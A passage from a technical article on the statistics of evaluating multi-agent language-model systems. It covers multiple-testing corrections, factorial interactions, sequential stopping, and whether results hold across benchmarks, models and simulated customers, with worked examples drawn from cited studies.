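Testing similar variants gives fewer independent chances of a high score by luck than testing the same number of unrelated ones. In Yang and Chen's calculations, the best of 27 related variants has to clear the same threshold as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how correlated their scores are. They chose 27 because Meta reportedly tested that many variants before releasing Llama 4. But variants that give mostly the same answers can still have fairly independent scores. In one family of fine-tuned models, the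 correlation was 0.90 over individual questions but only 0.46 for the score used in the ranking, because a small mathematics benchmark contributed 91% of that score's noise.

Readers rarely know how many variants researchers tried before publishing a result. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many unreported tries there could have been before a published lead would lose statistical support. Of 394 claims that one model beat the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 lacked that support even assuming a single try.

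### Three corrections on one list

Suppose the builder tests six factors, including the planner and the reviewer from earlier sections, on the same 100 bugs. Five have p-values below 0.05. The table shows the cut-offs that three standard corrections would apply to each factor.

| Factor | Gain | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test writer | 7.1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
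| Shared memory | 6.4 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Planner | 6.0 | 0.014 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Second programmer | 5.3 | 0.032 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Message format | 4.9 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Reviewer | 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result. Only the test writer passes.
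- Holm starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The test writer and shared memory pass. The planner fails, so everything below it fails too.
- Benjamini-Hochberg compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/6, finds the last one that passes, and accepts it along with everything above it. The first four factors pass.

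Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive among all the tests. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never yields fewer significant factors, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that it is easy to calculate. Both guarantees hold however the tests are correlated. Dunnett's test is slightly more lenient than Bonferroni because it uses the correlation that comes from comparing every factor with a shared baseline.

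Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the factors accepted. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. Benjamini-Hochberg suits screening, where a false positive only wastes a follow-up experiment, while Holm is better for a final claim that other builders will act on. The choice can change the result. In *ProactBench* (2026), three of the six correlations between one new measure and existing benchmarks were significant after Benjamini-Hochberg, and none were after Holm.

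The correction has to cover every test the builder ran, including those left out of the report. If the six factors above were the best of 20 tested, none would remain significant under any of the three corrections. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, therefore corrects over all 36 pairs of nine models, even though it highlights only eight of those pairs. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) likewise corrects over all 28 pairs, so that the number of tests does not depend on which systems performed best.

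Correcting for multiple tests makes missed effects more common. With six tests, a reviewer that truly adds 4 points would have only a 16% chance of reaching significance on 100 bugs after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 37% without it. Under the two-way rule of Fan and colleagues, a correction would therefore increase the number of helpful factors labeled "negative". More data can make up for this, and the amount needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Reaching 80% power takes about 295 bugs for a single test, 455 with a correction for six tests and 560 for 20.

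### 752 comparisons and no significant result

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on arcade-style games described in text. Each model played 30 levels, five from each of six games, and attempted every level five times. Six of the models also played with a second prompt that included the recent history of the game.

The paper makes 55 comparisons between the two prompts and 697 between pairs of models, each on a single level. It uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the wins between two groups at least as unevenly as observed. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 752 comparisons was significant.

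Five attempts on each side made this almost inevitable. The most extreme result is five wins against none, which has a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008. Five wins against one gives 0.048. Results of five against none would remain significant after the correction only if at least 9 of the 55 prompt comparisons, or 111 of the 697 model comparisons, were that extreme. Even if one prompt won 90% of the time and the other 10%, five attempts each would produce five wins against none only 35% of the time.

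Li and colleagues recognize that five attempts give too little power for comparing models. They write that the correction would push a p-value of 0.008 above 1, but this describes Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment depends on how many other p-values are small. They are less careful when comparing the two prompts, saying that differences "should be treated as noise" and suggesting that memory is not what limits the models.

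Their own totals contradict this. On the game Aliens, Llama-3.2-90b won none of its 25 attempts with the plain prompt and 13 of 25 with the history. Shuffling the attempts within each level gives a p-value below 0.0001, no matter how those 13 wins were spread over the five levels. The result would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction over all 36 combinations of model and game. Splitting the data by level hid this effect.

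The paper argues that some differences between models are practically meaningful despite not being statistically significant, because their effect sizes are huge. It measures effect size with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions after stretching the scale near 0 and 100%. The paper lists pairs with an h of at least 2.5, where 0.8 counts as large. But with five attempts per model, only five wins against none can give an h that high, so the effect size adds no information to the p-value of 0.008. That result is compatible with true win rates of 57% and 43%. If both models in every comparison had a true win rate of 50%, 697 comparisons would produce one or two such results by chance.

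The paper's other argument is much better. Over all 25 attempts at the game Zelda, o3-mini won 72% (interval 52 to 86%) and Llama-3.2-90b won none (interval 0 to 13%), so the models clearly differ on these levels. A few comparisons with 25 attempts each would have been more useful than hundreds with five attempts each.

### When one factor changes the effect of another

So far, each factor has had one effect to estimate. But a factor can help in one system and harm in another. Suppose the builder now has a team of several agents, and tries it with and without a reviewer in two topologies:

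| Success rate | Without reviewer | With reviewer | Effect of reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 58% | 66% | +8 points |
| Group chat | 66% | 58% | −8 points |
| Average | 62% | 62% | 0 points |

This is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors' settings. The reviewer's main effect is its average effect over both topologies, here zero. The interaction is the difference between its effects in the two topologies, here 16 points. Labeling the reviewer "no effect" based on the average would be wrong for both topologies, while "positive" or "negative" would be wrong for one of them.

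A builder who changes one thing at a time would not notice that the reviewer's effect depends on whether the group chat is already in use. Starting from a chain without a reviewer, one builder might try the group chat first, keep it because success rises to 66%, and then reject the reviewer. Another might add the reviewer first, keep it, and then reject the group chat. Both reach 66%, but they disagree about whether a reviewer helps. The calendar experiment of Chu and colleagues also left one combination untested, the protocol without memory.

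Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a strong interaction between two factors in a real team of three agents, which discussed a research topic and wrote a proposal. The outcome was the variety of the proposals, measured as an effective number of distinct ideas. The first factor, topology, was whether the agents spoke in turn from the start or first wrote down ideas without seeing one another's. The second was whether the prompt described them as senior researchers or first-year PhD students. Each of the four combinations ran 50 times on each of 20 topics.

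Writing separately first reduced variety by 0.46 among the senior researchers (from 3.13 to 2.67) but only by 0.04 among the students. The effect among students was not significant, but that alone does not show that the two effects differ. Chen and colleagues tested the difference directly and found it significant (p < 0.0001). The result concerns the variety of the ideas, not their quality, but someone building a system would have drawn different conclusions about this topology depending on a line in the prompt.

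Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. In the reviewer example, the effect in each topology has a standard error of about 2.45 points. If the two estimates are independent, their average has a standard error of 1.7 points and their difference 3.5 points. Detecting an interaction of a given size therefore takes four times as many bugs as detecting a main effect of the same size. An interaction of 16 points would still be easy to detect, but one of 4 points would usually be missed.

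The number of tests also grows quickly. The 12 variants in Kanamarlapudi and K are based on a framework of three factors with two settings each. Three such factors have eight combinations and seven effects: three main effects, three interactions between pairs, and one interaction among all three. If none of these effects were real, seven independent tests would still have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, so builders have to choose in advance which interactions to test.

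### Two models in three roles

*EO-Agents* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026) used a full 2 × 2 × 2 design, with either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 in each of three roles. The system proposes research that combines two NASA datasets. A filter agent selects promising pairs of datasets, a generator writes a hypothesis for each pair, and a judge rates the hypothesis from 1 to 5 for importance, tractability (how ready it is to carry out) and novelty.

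The four combinations of filter and generator produced 40 hypotheses each, or 160 in total. Both judges rated every hypothesis twice, once with descriptions of the datasets and once without, which made 640 judgments. Ghazanfari and colleagues then calculated what share of the variance in the ratings each factor explained.

The choice of judge explained 25.1% of the variance in importance scores, while the filter and generator together explained 0.34%. GPT-5.2 gave marks about 0.6 points higher. For tractability, whether the judge saw the dataset descriptions explained the most variance, 15.8%, and the choice of judge explained 4.6%. For novelty, the choice of judge explained 6.0%.

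Changing the judge changes how the hypotheses are scored without improving them, so the judge's large share does not make it the most important design factor. A builder who switched judges along with another factor could mistake higher scores from a more generous judge for an improvement in the team. The small shares for the filter and generator are also weaker evidence than 640 judgments might suggest, because each generator produced only 80 hypotheses and each hypothesis was judged four times.

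Ghazanfari and colleagues argue that the ranking of the hypotheses is stable even though the ratings are not, since 159 of the 160 changed by no more than 2 points across the four judgments. Two points is a lenient threshold on a five-point scale. Without the dataset descriptions, the two judges' ratings of importance correlated at only 0.35, so the choice of the most important hypotheses would depend a good deal on the judge.

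The design could also have shown whether each judge favors hypotheses written by its own model, which would be an interaction between generator and judge. The paper says it separates out such two-way interactions, but it reports variance shares only for single factors.

### Choices made after seeing the data

A builder can run many tests without noticing, because each choice made after looking at the results adds another comparison. If the reviewer has no effect on any of three unrelated metrics, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 14%. If the builder instead looks for an effect in each of ten code repositories, that chance is 40%. Even metrics that sound alike can give different results. Chen and colleagues note that measuring variety within each topic can rank conditions differently from measuring it over all topics together.

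Tuning the prompt for only one system is worse. If the builder tries 12 versions of the reviewer's instructions but leaves the baseline with its first prompt, luck adds up to 4 points, as above. Some versions may also be truly better, and then part of the gain attributed to the reviewer comes from careful prompt writing. More data would remove the luck but not this bias. The builder has to give the baseline as many prompt attempts as the reviewer, and do all the tuning on tasks outside the final comparison.

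The best protection against the other choices is a plan written before the first run. It should name the factors, the main metric, the test, the correction and the tests it covers, the number of runs, and the rule for excluding failed episodes. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), for example, groups its tests by experiment and outcome, with 10, 15 and 5 tests in the groups for three of its experiments, and applies the Holm correction within each group. The builder can still explore the data afterwards if the report presents those findings as ideas to test.

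### Confirming the winners on new tasks

The simplest way to test such ideas is to hold back some tasks. The builder screens many factors on one set of bugs, then tests the factors that pass on bugs that weren't used in the screening.

Rerunning the winner on the same bugs can still overstate its gain. In the example, a third of the variance comes from how well a factor happens to suit these 100 bugs, and more runs cannot reduce that part. Suppose the best of 12 versions with no real effect appeared to gain 4.0 points against its own baseline runs. Fresh runs of both systems would still show an average gain of about 1.3 points on the same bugs, but zero on new bugs.

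Screening also makes the correction milder, because it only has to cover the factors that reach the second stage. Suppose three of 20 factors survive, and the builder tests them on 295 new bugs. A true gain of 4 points would be significant 66% of the time with a Bonferroni correction for three tests, compared with 41% with a correction for all 20. A builder who adjusts the reviewer after seeing these results needs another set of bugs to test it again, because the first set has now influenced the design.

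### Stopping early without cheating

Stopping an expensive agent experiment as soon as the results look convincing can save money, but it makes false positives more likely. Suppose the builder tests a reviewer that has no effect, checks the results after every 20 bugs, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. Over 100 bugs, these five checks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to 14%. With ten checks it would be 19%, and with no limit on the number of bugs it would approach 100%.

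*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) recommends a method from clinical trials that allows for these checks. The builder fixes the number of checks in advance and uses a stricter cut-off at each one. For five checks, Pocock's version sets the p-value cut-off at about 0.016 for each, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. However, the experiment may have to run longer if the result stays unclear. For a true gain of 4 points and 80% power, the maximum rises from 295 bugs to about 360, although many experiments would stop well before that.

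The builder can also stop when a useful gain has become unlikely, or when the interval lies within the margin for equivalence. Arviv and colleagues do not correct for comparing several models, so a builder testing many factors must add a correction. When an experiment stops early because of a large estimated gain, that estimate tends to be exaggerated, like any estimate selected for being large.

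Other methods allow a check after every result. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation more efficient, calls them "anytime-valid" and notes that how much evaluation they save depends on how difficult the comparison is. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies one to programs that improve themselves by proposing several edited versions and keeping at most one. The method compares all the proposed versions with one shared baseline and reports that a specific version is good enough, that none is, or that the budget ran out before it could decide.

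It works like a series of bets. For each version, a bettor starts with $1 and bets, task by task, that the version beats the required improvement. The version is accepted if the money reaches $320. If the version does not truly beat the required improvement, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching $320 is at most 1 in 320, however often anyone checks. With eight versions, the chance of wrongly accepting any of them is therefore at most 8/320, or 2.5%. A similar calculation limits the chance of a false verdict of "none" to another 2.5%. These limits are guaranteed only if the tasks are in random order. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed order on public benchmark data, 21% of the verdicts were wrong.

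The method was tested on a small Qwen model that rewrote its own instructions, with eight new versions per round. The method needed only 19% of the possible scores on average, and all 384 replayed decisions were correct. A common shortcut did far worse. It accepts the first version that beats the baseline on a handful of tasks without losing on a few control tasks. In 58% of replays with three tasks, this rule accepted a version that did not meet the requirements. The figure rose to 77 to 79% with 10 or 30 tasks, probably because ties, which the rule rejects, become rarer.

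When each rule guided a separate self-improvement process, the three-task rule accepted 22 versions, 18 of them wrongly, and the score on mathematics problems fell by 0.8 points. The betting method accepted three versions, and the score rose by 11.2 points. The betting method's error guarantee applies only to the fixed set of tasks used in each round, so Wang and colleagues also tested the final instructions from their six original sequences of rewrites on 500 new mathematics problems. The average gain was 4.9 points, with a standard error of 1.9.

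## Does a label hold for other tasks and models?

Testing a winner on new bugs shows whether its gain holds for similar tasks and the same language model. Labels such as "reviewers help" usually extend to other benchmarks and models, and testing more bugs of the same kind cannot support that. The builder's whole experiment of 1,000 episodes covers only one cell, which is one combination of a model and a benchmark.

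### The same design on six benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

The teams differ in who communicates with whom. In an independent team, the agents work separately and an aggregator combines their outputs. A centralized team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work, agents in a decentralized team debate with each other, and a hybrid team uses some of both. Every system had the same prompts and tools, and the single agent got more rounds of reasoning to compensate for working alone.

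The table shows average success rates for the single agent and the centralized team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 | −3.1% |
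| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 | −50.3% |

A builder would label the centralized team strongly positive after testing it only on financial analysis, but strongly negative after testing it only on crafting. Across all four kinds of team, the relative changes range from −70.0%, for the independent team on PlanCraft, to +80.8%.

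Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a task divides into parts. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news, but crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order. In the PlanCraft records, teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and two benchmarks with large effects are too few to test it well.

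Kim and colleagues report an average change of −0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from −58.7% to +77.2%. These limits match the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 24 changes (four kinds of team on six benchmarks). The interval therefore appears to describe how much the changes vary across teams and benchmarks, and it gives little information about how precisely the data determine the average.

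An interval for the average would be narrower. All four teams gained at least 57% on Finance Agent and lost at least 39% on PlanCraft, so the 24 changes are not independent. If they were, their standard deviation of 37.5 percentage points would give a standard error of 37.5/√24, or 7.7, and an interval from about −16% to +16%. Using the six benchmark averages as the data widens the interval to roughly −42% to +41%.

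### Where does coordination stop paying?

To predict which tasks suit a team, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to the 260 success rates. It has 19 predictors, including the model's general ability, the number of tools and the amount of communication. Three terms produce the best-known result:

Success rate = … + 0.250B + 0.040A − 0.236(B × A)

B is the single agent's success rate in the same setting and A is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents changes the prediction in proportion to 0.040 − 0.236B. This is zero at B = 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. More agents should help when the single agent's success rate is below that and hurt when it is above.

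The crossing point is uncertain. The coefficient 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if −0.236 were exactly right, the crossing's interval would run from 0.31 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.66 above it. The calculation also holds the measures of communication and efficiency constant, although they differ between a single agent and every team.

The larger problem is that 260 configurations are not 260 independent observations. They come from six benchmarks, and anything peculiar to one benchmark affects at least 40 of them at once. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with standard errors clustered by benchmark:

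| Term | Ordinary p-value | Clustered p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline (B) | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Baseline × number of agents (B × A) | 0.004 | 0.105 |

The 45% rule depends on the B × A term, which is no longer significant. A separate check, a Holm correction for multiple testing over all 19 coefficients, raises that term's p-value to 0.084. Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the term for B alone remains significant in both checks. But the B term only means that systems of every kind score higher where a single agent does well. It would be just as large if adding agents always gave the same benefit.

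A related term gives the rule some support. Designs in which errors spread more easily do worse at high baselines (clustered p = 0.030), though this is one of 19 coefficients. With only six clusters, clustered standard errors tend to be too small, so the p-value of 0.105 may still be too low. Kim and colleagues describe such standard errors as conservative when there are few clusters, which is the opposite of the usual problem.

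### Fifteen correct predictions out of 16

Kim and colleagues also checked the rule directly on 16 cells, eight models on each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it matched the results in 15. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the rule predicted a loss but the best team scored 70% and the single agent 65%. One of the 15 matches was borderline because Gemini 2.5 Pro's baseline on Terminal-Bench was exactly 45%, and all four teams scored below it.

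Each system attempted only 20 tasks per cell, so a typical interval extends 20 points to either side of a score. The comparison also set the single agent against only the highest-scoring of the four teams. If all five systems were equally good and the run-to-run variance was 0.10, as in the reviewer example, the highest-scoring team would still beat the single agent by about 7 points on average. This makes the rule look more accurate at baselines below 45%, where it predicts a gain, and less accurate above 45%. Its correct predictions at high baselines are therefore more convincing.

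The regression was less accurate on new models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best on BrowseComp-Plus, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid team scored between 39% and 44%, and another team beat it with each model. The reported 87% accuracy in choosing the best design comes from held-out configurations of the same six benchmarks used to fit the regression.

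A crossing point makes sense in theory, but it need not be the same everywhere. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyzes a debate in which, each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, the round adds (1 − p)a to that share and subtracts pb, so accuracy rises only when p is below a/(a + b). The crossing point is 67% when a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and 33% when a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. How easily agents persuade one another presumably depends on the model and the task, so the crossing point would too.

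Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives reasons why results like these cannot easily establish a threshold. Success rates have a ceiling, so a team can score at most 10 points above a single agent that scores 90%, but it can score far more than 10 points below. Baselines also differ by benchmark and model family, which may affect teams in other ways. Finally, the systems do not always use equal computing resources.

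### The rule meets a customer

Kim and colleagues present 45% as a practical rule for the settings they studied, in all of which the agents work without a user. In October 2026, Yang and Shi ran a study mainly to test whether the rule also holds on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which another language model plays the customer.

They wrote down the hypotheses, tests and rules for interpreting the results in advance, and published a dated log of every change. They would count the rule as transferring if the team's advantage fell as single-agent ability rose, and reached zero when that ability was near 45%. Each cell had the 50 tasks and three runs described earlier, and the intervals come from the task bootstrap.

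The three agents in the team shared a limit on the tokens they could write per conversation, set at four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's use. Messages between them counted toward the limit. The single agent had no limit, but it never wrote that many tokens in a conversation.

The table gives the team's gain in points for the 13 cells that passed the study's mechanical checks, with the single agent's success rate in brackets.

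| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | +2.7 (42.7%) | −23.3 (68.0%) | −13.3 (32.7%) |
| GPT-5 mini | −16.7 (74.7%) | −28.0 (76.0%) | −11.3 (77.3%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −16.0 (78.7%) | −36.0 (77.3%) | −22.0 (34.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −25.3 (80.7%) | −54.7 (80.0%) | −80.7 (91.3%) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | – | – | −71.3 (94.7%) |

The team did worse in 12 cells, each with an interval entirely below zero. The exception was GPT-5 nano on airline tasks, where the effect is undetermined because the interval runs from −6.7 to +12.7 points.

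In that cell, the single agent's score was too close to 45% for the rule to make a clear prediction. The rule was right in 10 of the other 12 cells, which gives p = 0.039 against a coin toss. A better baseline is to always use the single agent, which would have been right in all 12. The rule differs from that baseline only when the single agent scores below 45%. In both of those cells, it predicted that the team would do better, but the team did worse, by 13 and 22 points.

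The token limit explains part of this. Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens account for 74% of its average loss over the 13 cells. Without a limit, the team matched the single agent in one of the two low-scoring cells, using 5.5 times as many tokens. It still lost by 10 points in the other.

### A check that the team failed

A team can lose because coordination does not help or because someone built it badly. To tell these apart, Yang and Shi set five validity checks in advance. Four covered mechanical faults, such as replies cut off by a token limit. The fifth required that at least 90% of the planner's orders to change a customer's records be carried out exactly as written.

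No cell passed the fifth check. Overall, the team carried out only 25% of the planner's orders as written. Only the database agent could see the tool definitions, so the planner often named tools that did not exist or mislabeled their inputs. The database agent corrected many of these orders and refused or diverted 41% of all orders.

The plan was to fix the problem and rerun the experiment. Yang and Shi built a version in which the planner sees the tool definitions, and in a small trial the share rose to 72% (13 of 18 orders). They did not rerun the experiment with this version, and they report this as a deviation from the plan.

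The team's planner cannot see the tools, which limits the label more than the p-values do. The data show that this team harms performance in these settings, but not that a team with a better-informed planner would. In an additional test, Yang and Shi gave one agent the team's routine of planning and reviewing, with the same token limit. On telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. The routine itself was therefore harmless there, but this agent could also see the tool definitions, so the team's loss could come from dividing the work or from hiding the tools.

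### Changing the simulated customer

Yang and Shi used GPT-5.2 as the customer in every cell, then repeated three airline cells with GPT-4.1, the benchmark's default. With GPT-5 nano as the agent, the team's gain rose from +2.7 to +10.0 points (interval +1.3 to +19.3). A two-way rule would change the label for the same team on the same tasks from "negative" to "positive".

The two gains differ by 7.3 points, with an interval from −3.3 to +18.0, so chance rather than the new customer could explain the change. In the other two cells, the team's losses grew by 3.3 and 4.0 points, and chance could explain these changes too.

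Other studies leave no doubt that the choice of customer can affect the scores themselves:

- *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and found a difference of nearly 9 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet as the customer.
- *UserProxyBench* (2026) did the same with a GPT-5.5 agent, whose average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.
- *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a shift of 23.7 points for GLM-4.5-Air on retail tasks, from 57.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer to 80.7% with Sonnet 5.

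A customer who makes every system's job easier by the same amount doesn't affect a comparison, because the change cancels out in the difference, as task difficulty does. In the *Rufus-Air* tests, the ranking of four models on telecom tasks was the same with all three customers. But a customer who suits one design better can distort the comparison. For example, a team might cope well with a customer who gives all the details at once and badly with one who reveals them bit by bit.

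An agent can also score high with an unrealistic simulated customer. In *UserProxyBench*, the most common fault in simulated customers was disclosing information too early, which hardly changed the agent's success rate. The agent scored 0.947 on telecom tasks with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, but the two models scored 0.474 and 0.737 for their own behavior as customers. To find out whether a label holds for real customers, a builder should repeat the comparison with several simulated customers and then check it with people.

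### How noise creates a slope

The 45% rule implies that a team's gain falls as the single agent's score rises. Fitting a line to a plot of gain against score is not a reliable test of this, because the line would slope downward even if the two were unrelated. If the single agent has an unlucky set of runs, its score is too low and the team's gain over that score is too high, which moves the point left and up on the plot.

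Yang and Shi derive the size of this effect. Let p be the single agent's true success rate in a cell and P = p + e its measured rate, where e is noise. The team's true advantage is g + βp, so β is the slope the builder wants to know. With noise u in the team's score, the measured gain is:

Δ = g + βp + u − e

The fitted slope follows in four steps, if the two noise terms are independent of each other and of p:

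1. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of Δ and P divided by the variance of P.
2. The variance of P is σ_p² + σ_e², the variance of the true rates across cells plus the variance of the noise.
3. The covariance is βσ_p² − σ_e². The last term appears because e enters P with a plus sign and Δ with a minus sign.
4. Write λ for σ_p²/(σ_p² + σ_e²), the share of the variation in measured baselines that is real. The slope is then λβ − (1 − λ).

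If λ is 0.9 and the team's true advantage does not depend on the baseline (β = 0), the fitted slope is −0.1. A cell with a baseline 20 points lower would seem to gain 2 points more from the team, purely because of noise. Testing both systems on the same tasks partly cancels the luck in the choice of tasks, but not the luck in the runs.

In the 16 cells where Kim and colleagues checked their rule, the single-agent scores have a standard deviation of about 22 points. With 20 tasks, one run each and a run-to-run variance of 0.10, noise would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. It would create a false slope of −7²/22², or about −0.1, in the team's gain against the single-agent score. The centralized team's published gains have a slope of about −0.43, so this noise explains only part of the pattern. In those cells, the team's advantage probably did shrink as the single agent improved.

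To avoid the false slope, Yang and Shi measured ability on other tasks. For a model's telecom cell, they used its average single-agent score on airline and retail tasks. No episode counts toward both this index and the telecom gain, so the same bad luck cannot affect both. The fitted slope then approaches λ′β, where λ′ is the share of the index's variation that is real, so noise can flatten a true slope but cannot create one.

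The drawback is that the index measures how strong a model is in general, which can differ from how well it does on a particular kind of task. GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite have indices of 55% and 78%, but they scored only 33% and 34% on telecom tasks. If coordination helps whenever a task is hard for the model, this index could miss the effect. An alternative is to take the baseline and the gain from different runs of the same cell, which removes the run-to-run luck the two share. Yang and Shi also report this version, with a slope of −0.44 and an interval from −0.95 to +0.07.

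### Why a well-planned test settled nothing

The main test gave a slope of −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68. That interval is compatible with a steep fall, no relationship or a substantial rise. Yet before the study, Yang and Shi had calculated a power of 0.94 to detect a slope of −0.30.

Their power calculation assumed 18 cells, but only 12 were usable for this test. The main problem was that it assumed cells would lie off the line only because of chance variation in tasks and runs. The observed variance around the line was 18.6 times what such chance variation would produce, which makes the standard error about 4.3 times as large. With the uncertainty they found, the power to detect a slope of −0.30 was only about 8%.

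The reason is that particular models do unusually well or badly as teams in particular domains. In the table of results, GPT-5 mini's team lost 11 points on telecom tasks and Gemini 3 Flash's lost 81. Their 14-point difference in single-agent ability is far too small to explain that gap. Gemini 3 Flash's team lost only 25 points on airline tasks. More tasks or runs in the same 12 cells would only measure these peculiarities more precisely.

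### From the cells tested to the next one

A random-effects model treats these peculiarities as a source of variation in their own right. It assumes that the factor has a different true effect in each cell, and that these effects are scattered around an average:

Observed effect in a cell = average effect + the cell's own deviation + noise

The deviations have variance σ_c², and the noise comes from the tasks and runs within the cell. Medical researchers use the same model to combine clinical trials that differ in patients and treatments.

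A builder can use such a model to estimate the average effect and to predict the effect in a new cell. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) shows why reporting only the average is misleading. It compares eight real trials whose results agreed closely with 80 artificial ones whose results disagreed widely. Both sets gave exactly the same average and standard error, because the larger number of studies made up for the disagreement. A doctor could expect a similar effect in the next hospital only in the first case.

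A prediction interval answers the question about a new cell. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula, here for k cells:

Average ± t × √(σ_c² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. As k grows, SE approaches zero but σ_c² does not, so the prediction interval never shrinks to a point. The 13 gains in the table provide an example, if we give each cell equal weight and treat the cells as independent:

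1. The average gain is −30.5 points. The gains have a standard deviation of 24.4 points, or a variance of 594.
2. The published intervals imply that noise within cells contributes a variance of about 24. Subtracting it leaves σ_c² = 570, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 24 points.
3. The standard error of the average is 24.4/√13, or 6.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −45 to −16.
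4. With 11 degrees of freedom, t is 2.20. The 95% prediction interval is −30.5 ± 2.20 × √(570 + 6.8²), or about −85 to +24.

The average effect is clearly negative, but the same team's effect in a new cell could range from an almost total loss to a large gain. Under this model, the team would help in about one new cell in eight. Even with unlimited cells of the same kind, the prediction interval would run from about −77 to +16.

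These figures are rough. The 13 cells come from only five models and three domains, so they hold less information than 13 independent ones. The formula also assumes that the true effects are normally distributed, but two of the gains, −71 and −81, lie far from the rest. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution with these intervals even when they cover the right share of new effects on average.

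The new cell must also resemble the old ones. Higgins and colleagues call this exchangeability, meaning there is no reason beforehand to expect a larger effect in one setting than in another. Another small model on another customer-service domain might qualify, but the financial research in which Kim and colleagues saw their largest gains would not, because that work is much easier to divide.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), which compares language models with other classifiers, makes this distinction in its labels. A result holds "on our datasets" if the average over the paper's test sets is significant. It counts as generalizable to new datasets only if it is also significant under a random-effects model. The second label still describes the average, so the paper also reports a prediction interval for a new dataset.

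By the same reasoning, it is better to test the reviewer in several cells than on more bugs in one cell. Suppose its true effect varies between cells with a standard deviation of 5 points, and testing it on 100 bugs in one cell has the usual standard error of 2.45 points. As an estimate of the average effect across cells, the result has a standard error of √(5² + 2.45²), or 5.6 points. Testing 600 bugs in the same cell would reduce this only to 5.1, whereas testing 100 bugs in each of six cells would reduce it to 2.3. If the reviewer adds 4 points on average, it would still do harm in about 21% of cells, so a builder with a different model or kind of task would need to test it again.
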